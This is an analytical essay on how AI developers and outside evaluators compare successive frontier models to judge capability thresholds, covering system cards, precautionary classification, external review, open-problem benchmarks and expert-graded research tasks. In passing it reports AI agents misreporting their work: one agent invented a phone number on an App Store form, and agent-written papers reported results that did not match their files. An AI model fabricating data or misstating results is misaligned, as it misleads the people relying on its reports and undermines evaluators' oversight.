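For most releases, Anthropic has avoided the threshold question by comparing the new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 judged that model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. For stronger models, Anthropic compared progress with the existing trend. It judged that the research capabilities of Mythos 5 matched the expected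 trend, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described that model's effect on internal research as "in line with current trends".

When developers clear a model this way, their safety decisions depend on how well they can compare similar models. The method is sound when the new model is clearly weaker. Anthropic (2026) reports that the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored well below Opus 5.5 on the company's capability index. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93, much closer to Opus 5.5's 169.12, though it was also weaker on most other tests.

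Small errors can add up if each newly cleared model becomes the reference for the next. Opus 5.5's research abilities, for instance, were "at or slightly above" those of Mythos 5.1. If each comparison can miss a three-point gain, four in a row can miss twelve points, most of a year's progress on the ECI. A developer can avoid this by also comparing each new model with one fixed older model.

An overall comparison can also miss a particular strength. Haiku 5.5 was generally weaker than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but it predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than either of them on one part of a biology test. This strength probably didn't matter, because Haiku 5.5 struggled to design new sequences and to complete long research tasks, but nobody could have known that from its overall score.

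### Assuming the threshold has been crossed

A developer that has no upper bound on a model's capabilities can treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this in part for Opus 4.6. It judged that the model fell short of the AI R&D-4 threshold but called the evidence a "gray zone". It therefore wrote a sabotage risk report that met the standard for a model above the threshold. Anthropic had promised such reports for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its policy would not depend on difficult and subjective judgements of capability.

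On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as critical and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could clearly rule out a higher risk level any longer, but Anthropic kept the lower classification for Opus 4.6 and added a report, while OpenAI restricted Astra before it had settled the question. OpenAI's August statement doesn't mean that Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor, because a developer could say the same thing if its tests were weaker.

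Precaution works well when a missed gap would be dangerous and the safeguards cause little disruption, but safeguards often block legitimate use. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cyber filters block some harmless requests. The broader biology safeguards on Opus 5.5 also restrict legitimate research, so Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 narrower ones after judging it less capable at developing new weapons. That judgment required comparing the models, which precaution is meant to make unnecessary.

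A precaution can also change too little. The Opus 4.6 sabotage report came out on 10 February, after the model's release, and a report doesn't restrict what a model can do. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, accepted the release decision but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down, though he considered other developers' systems worse. A developer also needs to know what the next level of safeguards is. For the threshold above AI R&D-4, Anthropic expected to need much stronger protections but had not yet worked them out in detail.

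### Asking outsiders to check

Outside assessors can examine evidence that a developer doesn't publish, and they have less reason to want a release to go ahead. When METR reviewed Opus 4.6, it found the error in the survey result because it could see the evidence behind it. Anthropic has also had outsiders test the models before more recent releases. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR and Frontier Design as testers. The cards for Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 describe outside test results as consistent with Anthropic's own conclusions on research ability.

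However, outside results that are consistent with the developer's are weak evidence when both sets of tests have the same limits. METR had almost run out of tasks that the best models couldn't do, so finding nothing that contradicts the developer may only mean that no available test could reveal a contradiction.

Outside reviewers also depend on the developer for access. METR worked on its review under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic veto publication as well as redact sensitive details. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants to remove the general veto in future. But readers can't know about a review that a developer has blocked, so published reviews may be more favourable than the full set.

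Careful review can take longer than the gap between releases. METR began its formal review on 6 March 2026, a month after the release of Opus 4.6, and gave Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic's most capable model was Mythos Preview, which METR's conclusions did not cover. Testing before release avoids that delay but leaves less time to question the developer's evidence. Outsiders may also lack the expertise to check every claim. Anthropic's argument depended on AI research being a good early warning for automation in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, which METR said it couldn't properly assess.

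## Research tasks with a measurable result

An open-ended research task can avoid the ceiling effect because its results have no preset maximum. If one model makes a program run ten times faster, the next can try for twenty. Neither model can copy a published answer, because nobody knows the solution when the test begins.

The tester doesn't have to be better at the task than the models, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Someone who couldn't have sped up a program can still time the faster version and confirm that its output is right. Epoch AI recommends problems that people don't know how to solve but whose solutions a computer can check.

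In some research tasks, a model tries to improve a number, such as a program's running time. In others, it tries to solve an open problem, such as a conjecture that nobody has proved or disproved. Each attempt to improve a number produces a measurement, so even a modest gap between two models can show up after a few runs. Most attempts at an open problem produce nothing, but a solution is hard to dismiss as luck.

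### Improving a number

RE-Bench, an early example from METR, has seven machine learning engineering problems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to compare AI agents with human experts under time limits, with results scored by a program. METR later made RE-Bench the hardest part of its time-horizon suite, which records only success or failure. This discards useful information, because if the pass mark is a fourfold speedup, a model that reaches a tenfold speedup and a successor that reaches a twentyfold speedup both pass.

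PostTrainBench gives an agent a fixed amount of time to post-train small language models, which means training them further after they have learned from large amounts of text. The agent's score depends on how well those models then answer test questions. Epoch AI argues that a benchmark like this isn't saturated when agents reach the human baseline, which is 51.1% here, and sees no reason for them to stop there. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, and a small model will probably stop improving well before that.

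The goal of the NanoGPT speed task is to train a language model of about GPT-2's level to a set quality as quickly as possible. Kirgis and colleagues cite a report by the company Prime Intellect that its agents had beaten the human baseline. The task can still separate later models, because they can try to cut the training time further.

Two generations of model compared on such a task should start from the same code, because cutting the running time of a heavily optimised program by 5% may be harder than halving that of a slow one. Even then, the newer model may have learned published improvements in training, so a task with a public record of past solutions can favour it unfairly.

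The number of attempts also affects the result. Suppose a model's speedups typically vary by a factor of about 1.65 between runs, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5 in their natural logarithm. The best of 30 attempts will typically be about 2.8 times the median. A developer who compared a new model's best of 30 with an old model's only attempt would typically measure a nearly threefold improvement even if the models were equally good.

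A fixed number also leaves out much of research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents can't use it to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that they should start over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's employees move from tasks someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button, to goals such as finding out why a network slows down, and eventually to deciding what a team should build next. Asking a model to make a program faster can test its ability to design an approach, but someone else has already decided what is worth doing.

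### Anthropic's training task

Anthropic asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 brought the program to about 3 times its original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview brought it to about 52 times its original speed in April 2026.

But Anthropic released Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview. The speedup grew about 17-fold over those four steps, so equal steps would each have roughly doubled it. Opus 4.1 was a small update, though, and if it brought no improvement here, the other three steps would have averaged a factor of 2.6.

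A large total gain doesn't mean that every release improved. On Anthropic's kernel task, Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, although Mythos Preview later beat both. The first and last results on the training task are strong evidence that it separates models released almost a year apart, but they don't establish that it separates every pair of successive models.

A modest number of repeated runs could settle that question. If results vary between runs as much as in the earlier example, about nine runs per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the speedup, and about 120 per model would give the same chance of detecting a 20% improvement. The tester should compare averages rather than best results, because the best of 30 runs is more than twice as noisy as their average.

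Even a precise result may reflect one trick that happens to suit this program. A developer would need to test the new model on several unrelated programs to find out whether it is generally better at such work.

A task without a preset maximum score can also have a physical limit. If one minute of the original 100-minute run is unavoidable, no model can make the program more than 100 times faster. A model that cuts the time to two minutes has a speedup of 50. A successor that removes half of the remaining avoidable time reaches about 67, and the next model to do the same reaches 80. The tester may not know where the limit is, so shrinking gains could mean either that the models have stopped improving or that little avoidable time is left.

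### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

When a developer announces that its model has solved an open problem, readers rarely learn how many others the model failed to solve or whether its predecessor could have solved the same problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addresses both omissions with a fixed list of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open in August 2026. Unlike the problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, they had no known answers.

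Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A separate program then checks that the proof is valid and that it concerns the right statement. The model has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. One of the two, problem 74, is about networks of points and lines in which joined points must have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it was very close to needing only two. Astra proved that three colours are always enough if the finite parts are close enough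 to needing two.

Astra won both of the problems on which the two models differed, which gives a p-value of 2 × (½)² = 0.5 under the exact McNemar test. If Astra and Sol were equally likely to win each of these problems, the same model would win both half the time. The result is therefore very weak evidence that Astra would solve more problems of this kind than Sol.

However, one valid solution proves that Astra can solve such a problem. A model can't realistically guess a long proof that passes a strict checker, the way it could guess a multiple-choice answer. Astra had no published solution to memorise, and nobody guided it during the attempt. The p-value concerns how often Astra and Sol succeed, and two solutions are too few to estimate that precisely.

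Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or a different harness. Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
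| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts show more about Astra's reliability than the benchmark score does. After the run that singled out problems 74 and 126, Astra solved problem 74 in all five further attempts and problem 126 in all three. Each solution cost less than $300. On an initial reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the solutions to each problem, so Astra wasn't just happening on the same argument each time.

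Problems 74 and 126 are good candidates for separating tasks, but there is little evidence about the older models. Sol made only one benchmark attempt at each problem, and it could fail a single attempt at problem 74 even if it had an even chance of solving it. To show with 95% confidence that Sol succeeds at most 10% of the time, a tester would need 29 failures in a row. At $300 an attempt, that would cost $8,700 for one problem.

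### What a score of zero hides

The tie between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is a floor effect. Fable 5.1 may be better at mathematics than Fable 5 but still not good enough to solve any of these 68 conjectures in one attempt. Even a model with a 3% chance of solving each one would score zero about one time in eight. The same applies to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The requirement to write proofs in Lean may have contributed to the zeros. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof that an OpenAI model produced for another Erdős problem. The Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a derivation of a deep result that the original proof could cite. A model that finds a correct argument but runs out of money while translating it into Lean gets the same score as a model with no useful ideas. Astra may therefore lead partly because it is better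 at Lean.

The budget also influences the score. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the test ran, so the software charged it at Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded Astra's third solution, to problem 1, because it had really cost $405. But charging both models at Sol's prices had given them roughly equal numbers of tokens, and on equal tokens Astra would have beaten Sol by three solutions to none, with a p-value of 0.25. The correction also couldn't undo the mistake's effect on Astra's behaviour, since the model had planned its work around a display that overstated its remaining budget.

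A tester could measure the gap between the models' success rates with a much larger list of problems. If a new model solves two in every 68 problems and its predecessor none, the tester needs about 270 problems for an 80% chance of seeing the six wins needed for statistical significance. At $300 an attempt, that is about $81,000 per model. The actual run cost roughly $20,000, and Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all its attempts with Astra.

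Easier open problems would probably be better for comparing adjacent generations. Adamczewski and Bloom mention OEIS Open, a set of 492 unsolved conjectures about number sequences. Many of these may matter little to mathematicians, but a tester can learn as much about two models from a minor conjecture as from a famous one, as long as one model solves it much more often than the other.

Repeating each problem would help too. Epoch AI runs models four times on each problem in a related benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026). That benchmark asks for objects that a program can check, such as a graph or a polynomial, which avoids the work of writing a formal proof. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems are impossible because no such object exists.

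### Why solved problems need replacing

An open problem loses much of its value as a test once somebody solves it, because later models may have seen the solution in training. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, though all of them had been open less than three months earlier. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

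A tester can still give all 68 problems to models whose training data ends before the solutions appeared. For later models, Epoch AI proposes removing the solved problems and comparing every model on the rest. This comparison is fair, but it removes the problems AI could solve and leaves the harder ones. All five of the original models scored zero on the remaining 51, so Astra and Sol would now be tied. Astra's successor could still be distinguished from them if it solved one.

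Epoch AI suggests that a later model's failures on problems an earlier model solved will remain informative, since such failures presumably mean the later model is weaker. How much one failure means depends on the problem. Astra failed problem 548 in two of three attempts, so a single failure on it by another model would mean very little. A failure on problem 74, which Astra solved every time, would be more surprising.

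A better remedy is to give a fresh batch of problems to the old and new models at the same time, before anyone publishes the answers. Neither model can then have seen a solution, and the tester doesn't have to compare results from different tests. However, the old model has to remain available, and the tester has to pay to run it again.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, could supply such batches. Its problems come from the contributors' own research. The contributors have already found short proofs but kept them unpublished, so the problems are known to be solvable, unlike open conjectures. In the second round, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and seven of the problems received at least one passing solution. That is far enough from both zero and ten to leave room for differences between models.

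Each batch is small, however. With ten problems and one attempt at each, a new model would have to do better than its predecessor on at least six and worse on none for its lead to be statistically significant. Grading also takes a lot of work. The second round needed 30 referees for 39 submissions, with two or three reading each one. They didn't know which system had written a solution, which keeps their expectations from biasing the comparison. Referees would have to repeat this work for every new model.

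### OpenAI's record of real research

In September 2026, OpenAI published a chart of how often coding agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them between January and July. An automated classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam read the success rates as flat, even though benchmark scores had risen quickly over the same months. If he is right, progress on tests with measurable results may barely help with real research.

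Naam's description is probably too strong for the chart as a whole. OpenAI says that success rates "generally increased across several difficulty buckets", meaning groups of tasks of similar length. By its later figures, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. If that group had been flat until July, the whole doubling would have had to happen between July and October. Still, OpenAI's wording allows for some groups that didn't improve, and a small rise can look flat beside the trend in benchmark scores.

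If researchers give better agents harder work, the success rate can stay the same. Suppose all the three-hour tasks in January are clearly specified and the agent completes 60% of them. By July, a better agent completes 80% of the clearly specified tasks, but half of the tasks are now vague, and it completes only 40% of those. Its overall success rate is still 60%. If January's agent could have completed only 20% of the vague tasks, it would have scored 40% on July's tasks.

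Some evidence supports this explanation. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks to agents. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code, but by August they also did much more technical troubleshooting and experiment monitoring. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for such changes, because when two tasks each take a person three hours, one can still be much harder for an agent than the other.

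The chart also counts a task as successful even if a person had to help. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. Needing fewer corrections than its predecessor therefore doesn't raise a new model's success rate. OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the success rate could move either way if such tasks became more common.

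Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour work that a program can mark as right or wrong, which selects for clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in real work, even within computer science. This objection applies to every test in this section that uses an automatic grader, including Anthropic's training task and FrontierMath Erdős. A model could become far better at finding proofs and speeding up programs without becoming much better at deciding which experiment to run.

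Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes an opposing argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models are especially good at, where great persistence turns up many fairly easy discoveries. If so, success on open conjectures should be a reasonable guide to success in AI research. That may be true of searching for a faster training method, but it is less convincing for research where nobody can quickly tell whether an idea has worked.

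The chart can't settle the disagreement, because both the researchers' work and the agents they used changed over time. OpenAI could test the competing explanations by giving a random sample of January's tasks to January's and July's models, with the code restored to its state at the time and no human help. If July's model did much better, the flat parts of the chart would probably reflect harder assignments. If it did no better, Naam would have strong evidence that benchmark progress wasn't carrying over to OpenAI's research.

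## Research tasks judged by experts

A program can measure how fast code runs or check a proof, but it can't judge decisions such as which experiment to run or when to give up on an approach. These decisions are hard to score because nobody sees how the alternatives would have turned out. Suppose an agent spends four days on one method and gets nowhere. Giving up on the second day would have been wise if another method works, but a mistake if the first method needed only one more day. An automatic grader would record the same failure in both cases.

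Even experts are poor judges of ideas that nobody has tried. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes reviewers who rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas, though less feasible. When experts carried out both sets, the advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. A tester who compared two models only by their proposed ideas could therefore pick the wrong one. Finished work is better evidence, but *Closing the Empirical Loop* notes that there is no objective test of a manuscript's quality, so its evaluation relied on expert reviewers.

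### Shadow evaluations

In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. Kirgis and colleagues developed the method because it combines an open-ended task with graders who have spent months on the same question. The agent can't look up the answer because the paper isn't public.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The first is about whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second is about designing an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm must go off when new data make the predictions less accurate, stay silent when the data have changed harmlessly, and work without access to the right answers.

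Claude Opus 4.8 attempted both questions in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. For each, it had $3,000 of API credit to pay for its own tokens, further credit for graphics processors, and full internet access. The original time limit was five days. When the agents submitted drafts that their own reviews rated "weak reject", Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day. The researchers also fixed a bug in the harness and asked for more readable rewrites.

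The original authors graded the papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. The personas paper got 2 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper got 1 ("strong reject"). The authors did like that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, and that the agents ran hundreds of hours of computation without trouble. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, but the agents solved every technical problem except the harness bug.

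Kirgis and colleagues traced the poor marks to five failures. Among them, the agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs. They tested their ideas on small hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as substantial findings. They also responded unimaginatively to criticism. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

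The agents also didn't backtrack far enough. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it began arguing that no detector based on the model's internal workings could do better than existing methods. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agents used their resources badly too. They left more than half of their API credit unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Fifth, the agents lost track of instructions. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit.

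The reviews are better evidence for the low marks than for this diagnosis. Some of the study's co-authors blame faulty reasoning or fixation on an early idea rather than a lack of creativity. The task also required the agents to write a paper, with no option to abstain, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results.

### Two strong models with similar results

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, with the same time and API budget. They report nearly all the same failures, including experiments too small to support Sol's conclusions, no novel contribution and a badly formatted draft, but they give no marks from the original authors for this run.

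The test therefore didn't separate these two strong models. They come from rival developers, but successive models from one developer could easily produce the same result. If both models fall well short of a publishable paper, two "reject" verdicts are little help in telling which came closer.

The records did show differences. Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, while Opus left most of its credit unused. Sol also found and used a real dataset whose contents had shifted, while Opus used artificial shifts almost exclusively. Kirgis and colleagues considered Sol's approach a significant improvement. But nobody can tell whether Sol is generally better at choosing data, because it had only one run, in a different harness.

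The pilot runs showed a larger difference. With its reasoning turned off, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature, wrote much worse and finished within a few days. Kirgis and colleagues didn't think those papers were good enough to send to the authors. They knew which papers came from which setting. They also revised the harness after the pilots, so reasoning may not explain the whole improvement.

The researchers have announced a follow-up with more papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 could be compared with Opus 4.8, but not fairly on the personas question, because they have since published their paper and Opus 5 could find it online. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so a poor result wouldn't show that the underlying model lacked them.

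In *Real science is harder than benchmarks* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues applied a similar method to the natural sciences. According to Kirgis and colleagues, experts compared papers written by AI systems with published originals by other researchers. Such graders have less reason to favour the original approach, but a model may already have seen the original.

### What a single long run can show

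Shadow evaluations are a kind of open-world evaluation, in which a tester runs a long, realistic task a few times and judges the result by reading the record closely. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what models can do. Benchmarks overstate capabilities because a task specified precisely enough to grade automatically can also be trained on. They understate capabilities when an agent fails because of an incidental obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, which a person can remove in one run but not in hundreds.

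In their first experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had forgotten where to find its login details.

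The record also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. A benchmark that recorded only whether Apple published the app would have missed both faults.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations "cannot cleanly rank models". With only a few runs, luck can affect the result more than the choice of model does, and the information available online changes over time. They recommend using the method to find out what an agent can do under favourable conditions.

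Models are hard to rank partly because of cost, but some open-world tasks are cheap to repeat. The App Store experiment cost about $1,000, but $975 of that went on checking whether Apple had made a decision. Building and submitting the app cost $25, so 32 runs that stopped just before submission would cost at most $800. The main problem would be a ceiling effect, since Opus 4.6 already needed only one avoidable intervention, though graders could still compare the quality of the apps. By contrast, an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000, so 32 runs would cost about $640,000.

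A single success by the new model is more informative if the old model has already failed many times. Suppose the old model has failed ten times and the new one succeeds on its only attempt. If the models were equally good and exactly one of the eleven runs succeeded, the chance that it was the new model's run would be one in eleven. The old model would have to fail nineteen times to reduce this chance to one in twenty, so a developer who wants to call the success an improvement has to run the old model many times.

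### How far to trust the graders

Expert judgement is noisy even when the experts don't know who wrote a paper. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions. About half of the variation in scores was subjective. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

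The last two figures are consistent if each committee accepts about 25 papers in 100. Disagreement on 25 papers then means each committee accepts 12 or 13 that the other rejects, half of its accepted papers. Two committees choosing at random would disagree on about 37 or 38, so reviewers do only slightly better than chance. One acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an AI system does good research, especially if its developer submitted many papers and reported only the accepted ones.

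Shadow evaluations use graders who know the subject much better, but the grading isn't blind. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. They were also co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which the study discloses. Bias probably doesn't explain such low marks, because the reviews identify specific faults, and many of the same faults appear in the agents' own AI reviews. But those AI reviews never recommended accepting a final draft, so they may have been harsh on everything.

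A general dislike of AI writing would lower both models' marks and mostly cancel out in a comparison, unless it pushed both to the bottom of the scale. The authors' attachment to their own approach could distort the comparison more. If the old model imitates their method and the new one finds something better, they may still prefer the old model's paper.

AI reviewers are cheaper than human reviewers but worse at telling papers apart. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, on 200 ICLR 2025 submissions. Its average score was 5.59 out of 10 for accepted papers and 5.34 for rejected ones, a gap of 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers. That comparison favours the humans because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted. The AI reviewer was also the most lenient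 reviewer in the shadow evaluations. It recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its praise too much weight.

Giving graders access to the code and results can change a comparison substantially. Zhang and colleagues had three agents write 39 computer science papers each. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 points more than Codex with GPT-5.4 when the papers were judged on the manuscripts alone. That lead shrank to 0.09 when the three agents reviewed all the papers with the underlying files available. The researchers also did their own inspection and found reported results that didn't match the files in 31% of Claude Code's papers and 5% of Codex's. A grader who saw only the manuscripts would have given credit for some of those results.

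A reader can't detect other flaws from a single finished paper, even an honest one. *The more you automate, the less you see* found that in 1,000 runs of a system called Agent Laboratory, over 80% of the system's choices of test data came from the first four datasets listed in the prompt.

These problems weaken the strongest claims of success. *ScientistTwo* (2026) claims that its system can produce expert-level research, but the evidence includes scores from two AI reviewers, one of them the Stanford reviewer. Because the Stanford reviewer barely distinguishes accepted papers from rejected ones, its high scores don't establish that the research is expert-level.

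### Grading against scientists' conditions

Experts can reduce the work of grading by specifying in advance what a good paper must contain. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 open problems from ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. Each scientist proposed a follow-up to one of their own papers and set conditions for success. An AI judge then checked the agents' papers, code and records against those conditions, taking about 28 minutes per paper.

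None of the 135 papers from nine agents met all the conditions, so the main score didn't separate the models. Results did differ on the integrity check, which covers invented work and claims that contradict the records. GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, passed on none.

Neither difference is statistically significant. Even if Astra passed every problem that Sol passed, it would have five gains and no losses, one gain short of significance. Opus 5.5 has only four gains over Opus 5. Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own papers. That wouldn't directly explain why Opus 5.5 also scored higher than Opus 5.

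Integrity is only part of research ability, and the integrity check is strict because a paper fails if it fails a single item. Opus 4.8 passed the check on none of the 15 problems, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the same model had hidden or misrepresented experiments in its final papers. The strictness of the check probably explains part of this difference, though the two studies also used different tasks.

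A tester can also score how an agent works rather than its result. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract an agent's claims and experiments from its record, then counts how often the agent does things like test its assumptions or deal with contrary evidence. On PostTrainBench tasks, GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on all four measures. For running informative experiments, for example, GPT-5.6 scored 0.42 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.51.

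That doesn't show GPT-5.6 is a worse researcher, because a model that writes down less of its reasoning also scores lower. The method can credit an experiment only if the record includes the question it was meant to answer. Shi and colleagues also measured research habits, such as whether an agent persists with an idea after a setback. The choice of model typically explained 43% of the variation in a habit, and the choice of task only 7%. Records like these may show that two generations work differently without showing which works better.

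### A fair comparison of two generations

A comparison should give both models the same unpublished questions at the same time, with the same budget and tools. Comparing a new result with an old published one is much less reliable. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) compares Claude Opus 5.5 with published results for GPT-6 Astra on a series of research experiments, but only one experiment had conditions that matched closely enough for a direct comparison.

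Each model then needs repeated runs. If the gap between the models equals the standard deviation of the marks from run to run, an 80% chance of detecting it requires

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 16

independent runs per model. At $3,000 a run, the 32 runs would cost up to $96,000 in API credit, before computing for experiments and experts' time. If the agents spent only 40% of their allowance, as Opus 4.8 did on the TabPFN question, the bill would be about $38,000. If the gap were half as large, the comparison would need about 63 runs per model and up to $378,000.

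Spreading those runs over many questions is better than repeating two questions many times, because a new model may improve more on some questions than on others. Suppose the standard deviation of the improvement across questions is half the run-to-run standard deviation. With 16 runs per model, two questions attempted eight times each give only about a 52% chance of detecting the average gap, while eight questions attempted twice each give about 72%. But the tester then needs eight unpublished papers whose authors are willing to take part.

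The estimate of 16 runs assumes that the standard deviation already includes disagreement between graders. If it covers only differences in the papers' true quality, and a single grader's errors vary just as much, the tester needs 32 runs per model with one grader per paper, or 24 with two. Across both models, the second grader adds 32 reviews but saves 16 runs, or up to $48,000, so it is worth paying for if a review costs less than about $1,500.

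With two graders, the tester could also pair one of the original paper's authors with an outside expert who has no favourite approach. The tester should put all the papers into the same format, remove the models' names and present the papers in random order. The code and records may reveal which model produced them, so someone other than the graders could check those. Graders may still recognise a model's style, so the tester should ask them to guess which model wrote each paper and check whether the guesses influenced the marks.

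Experts' time could easily cost more than the models. Two graders for each of 48 papers means 96 reviews, or 192 working days at two days per review. With eight questions, each original author would have to review six papers on a question they have already answered, which would take 12 days.

The 1-to-6 scale also makes the models harder to tell apart when both write poor papers. Suppose the new model's papers are better by one standard deviation, but 98% of the old model's papers and 84% of the new model's still get the lowest mark. Detecting the difference would then take about 66 runs per model instead of 16. Graders could avoid this problem by reading one paper from each model on the same question and choosing the better one. With the same gap in quality and no grading errors, the new model's paper would win 76% of the time, and about 30 pairs would be enough.

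The tester can also decide beforehand which research decisions to look for in the records. The shadow evaluations suggest several, such as testing a method on real data, returning to an abandoned idea when a better experiment becomes possible, and starting again after repeated rejection. A new model could make these decisions better while its papers still got the lowest mark. Because the list comes from failures of Opus 4.8, both models need to work on fresh questions. The tester should count runs rather than individual decisions, since one bad choice early in a run can cause many later ones.

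This comparison would still not test how well models choose research questions, because the experts supply them. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) lets an agent choose its own question within an area. AI reviewers rated the resulting papers low on novelty and generality, and the study concludes that such agents most need to improve at finding questions that matter. Testers can include this ability by giving both models only a research area, but graders then have to compare papers on different subjects, which will probably make their marks less consistent.

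Before paying for the full test, a tester could run both models once on four questions. If all eight papers are so bad that graders can't choose between them, finding easier questions would be better than paying for more runs.
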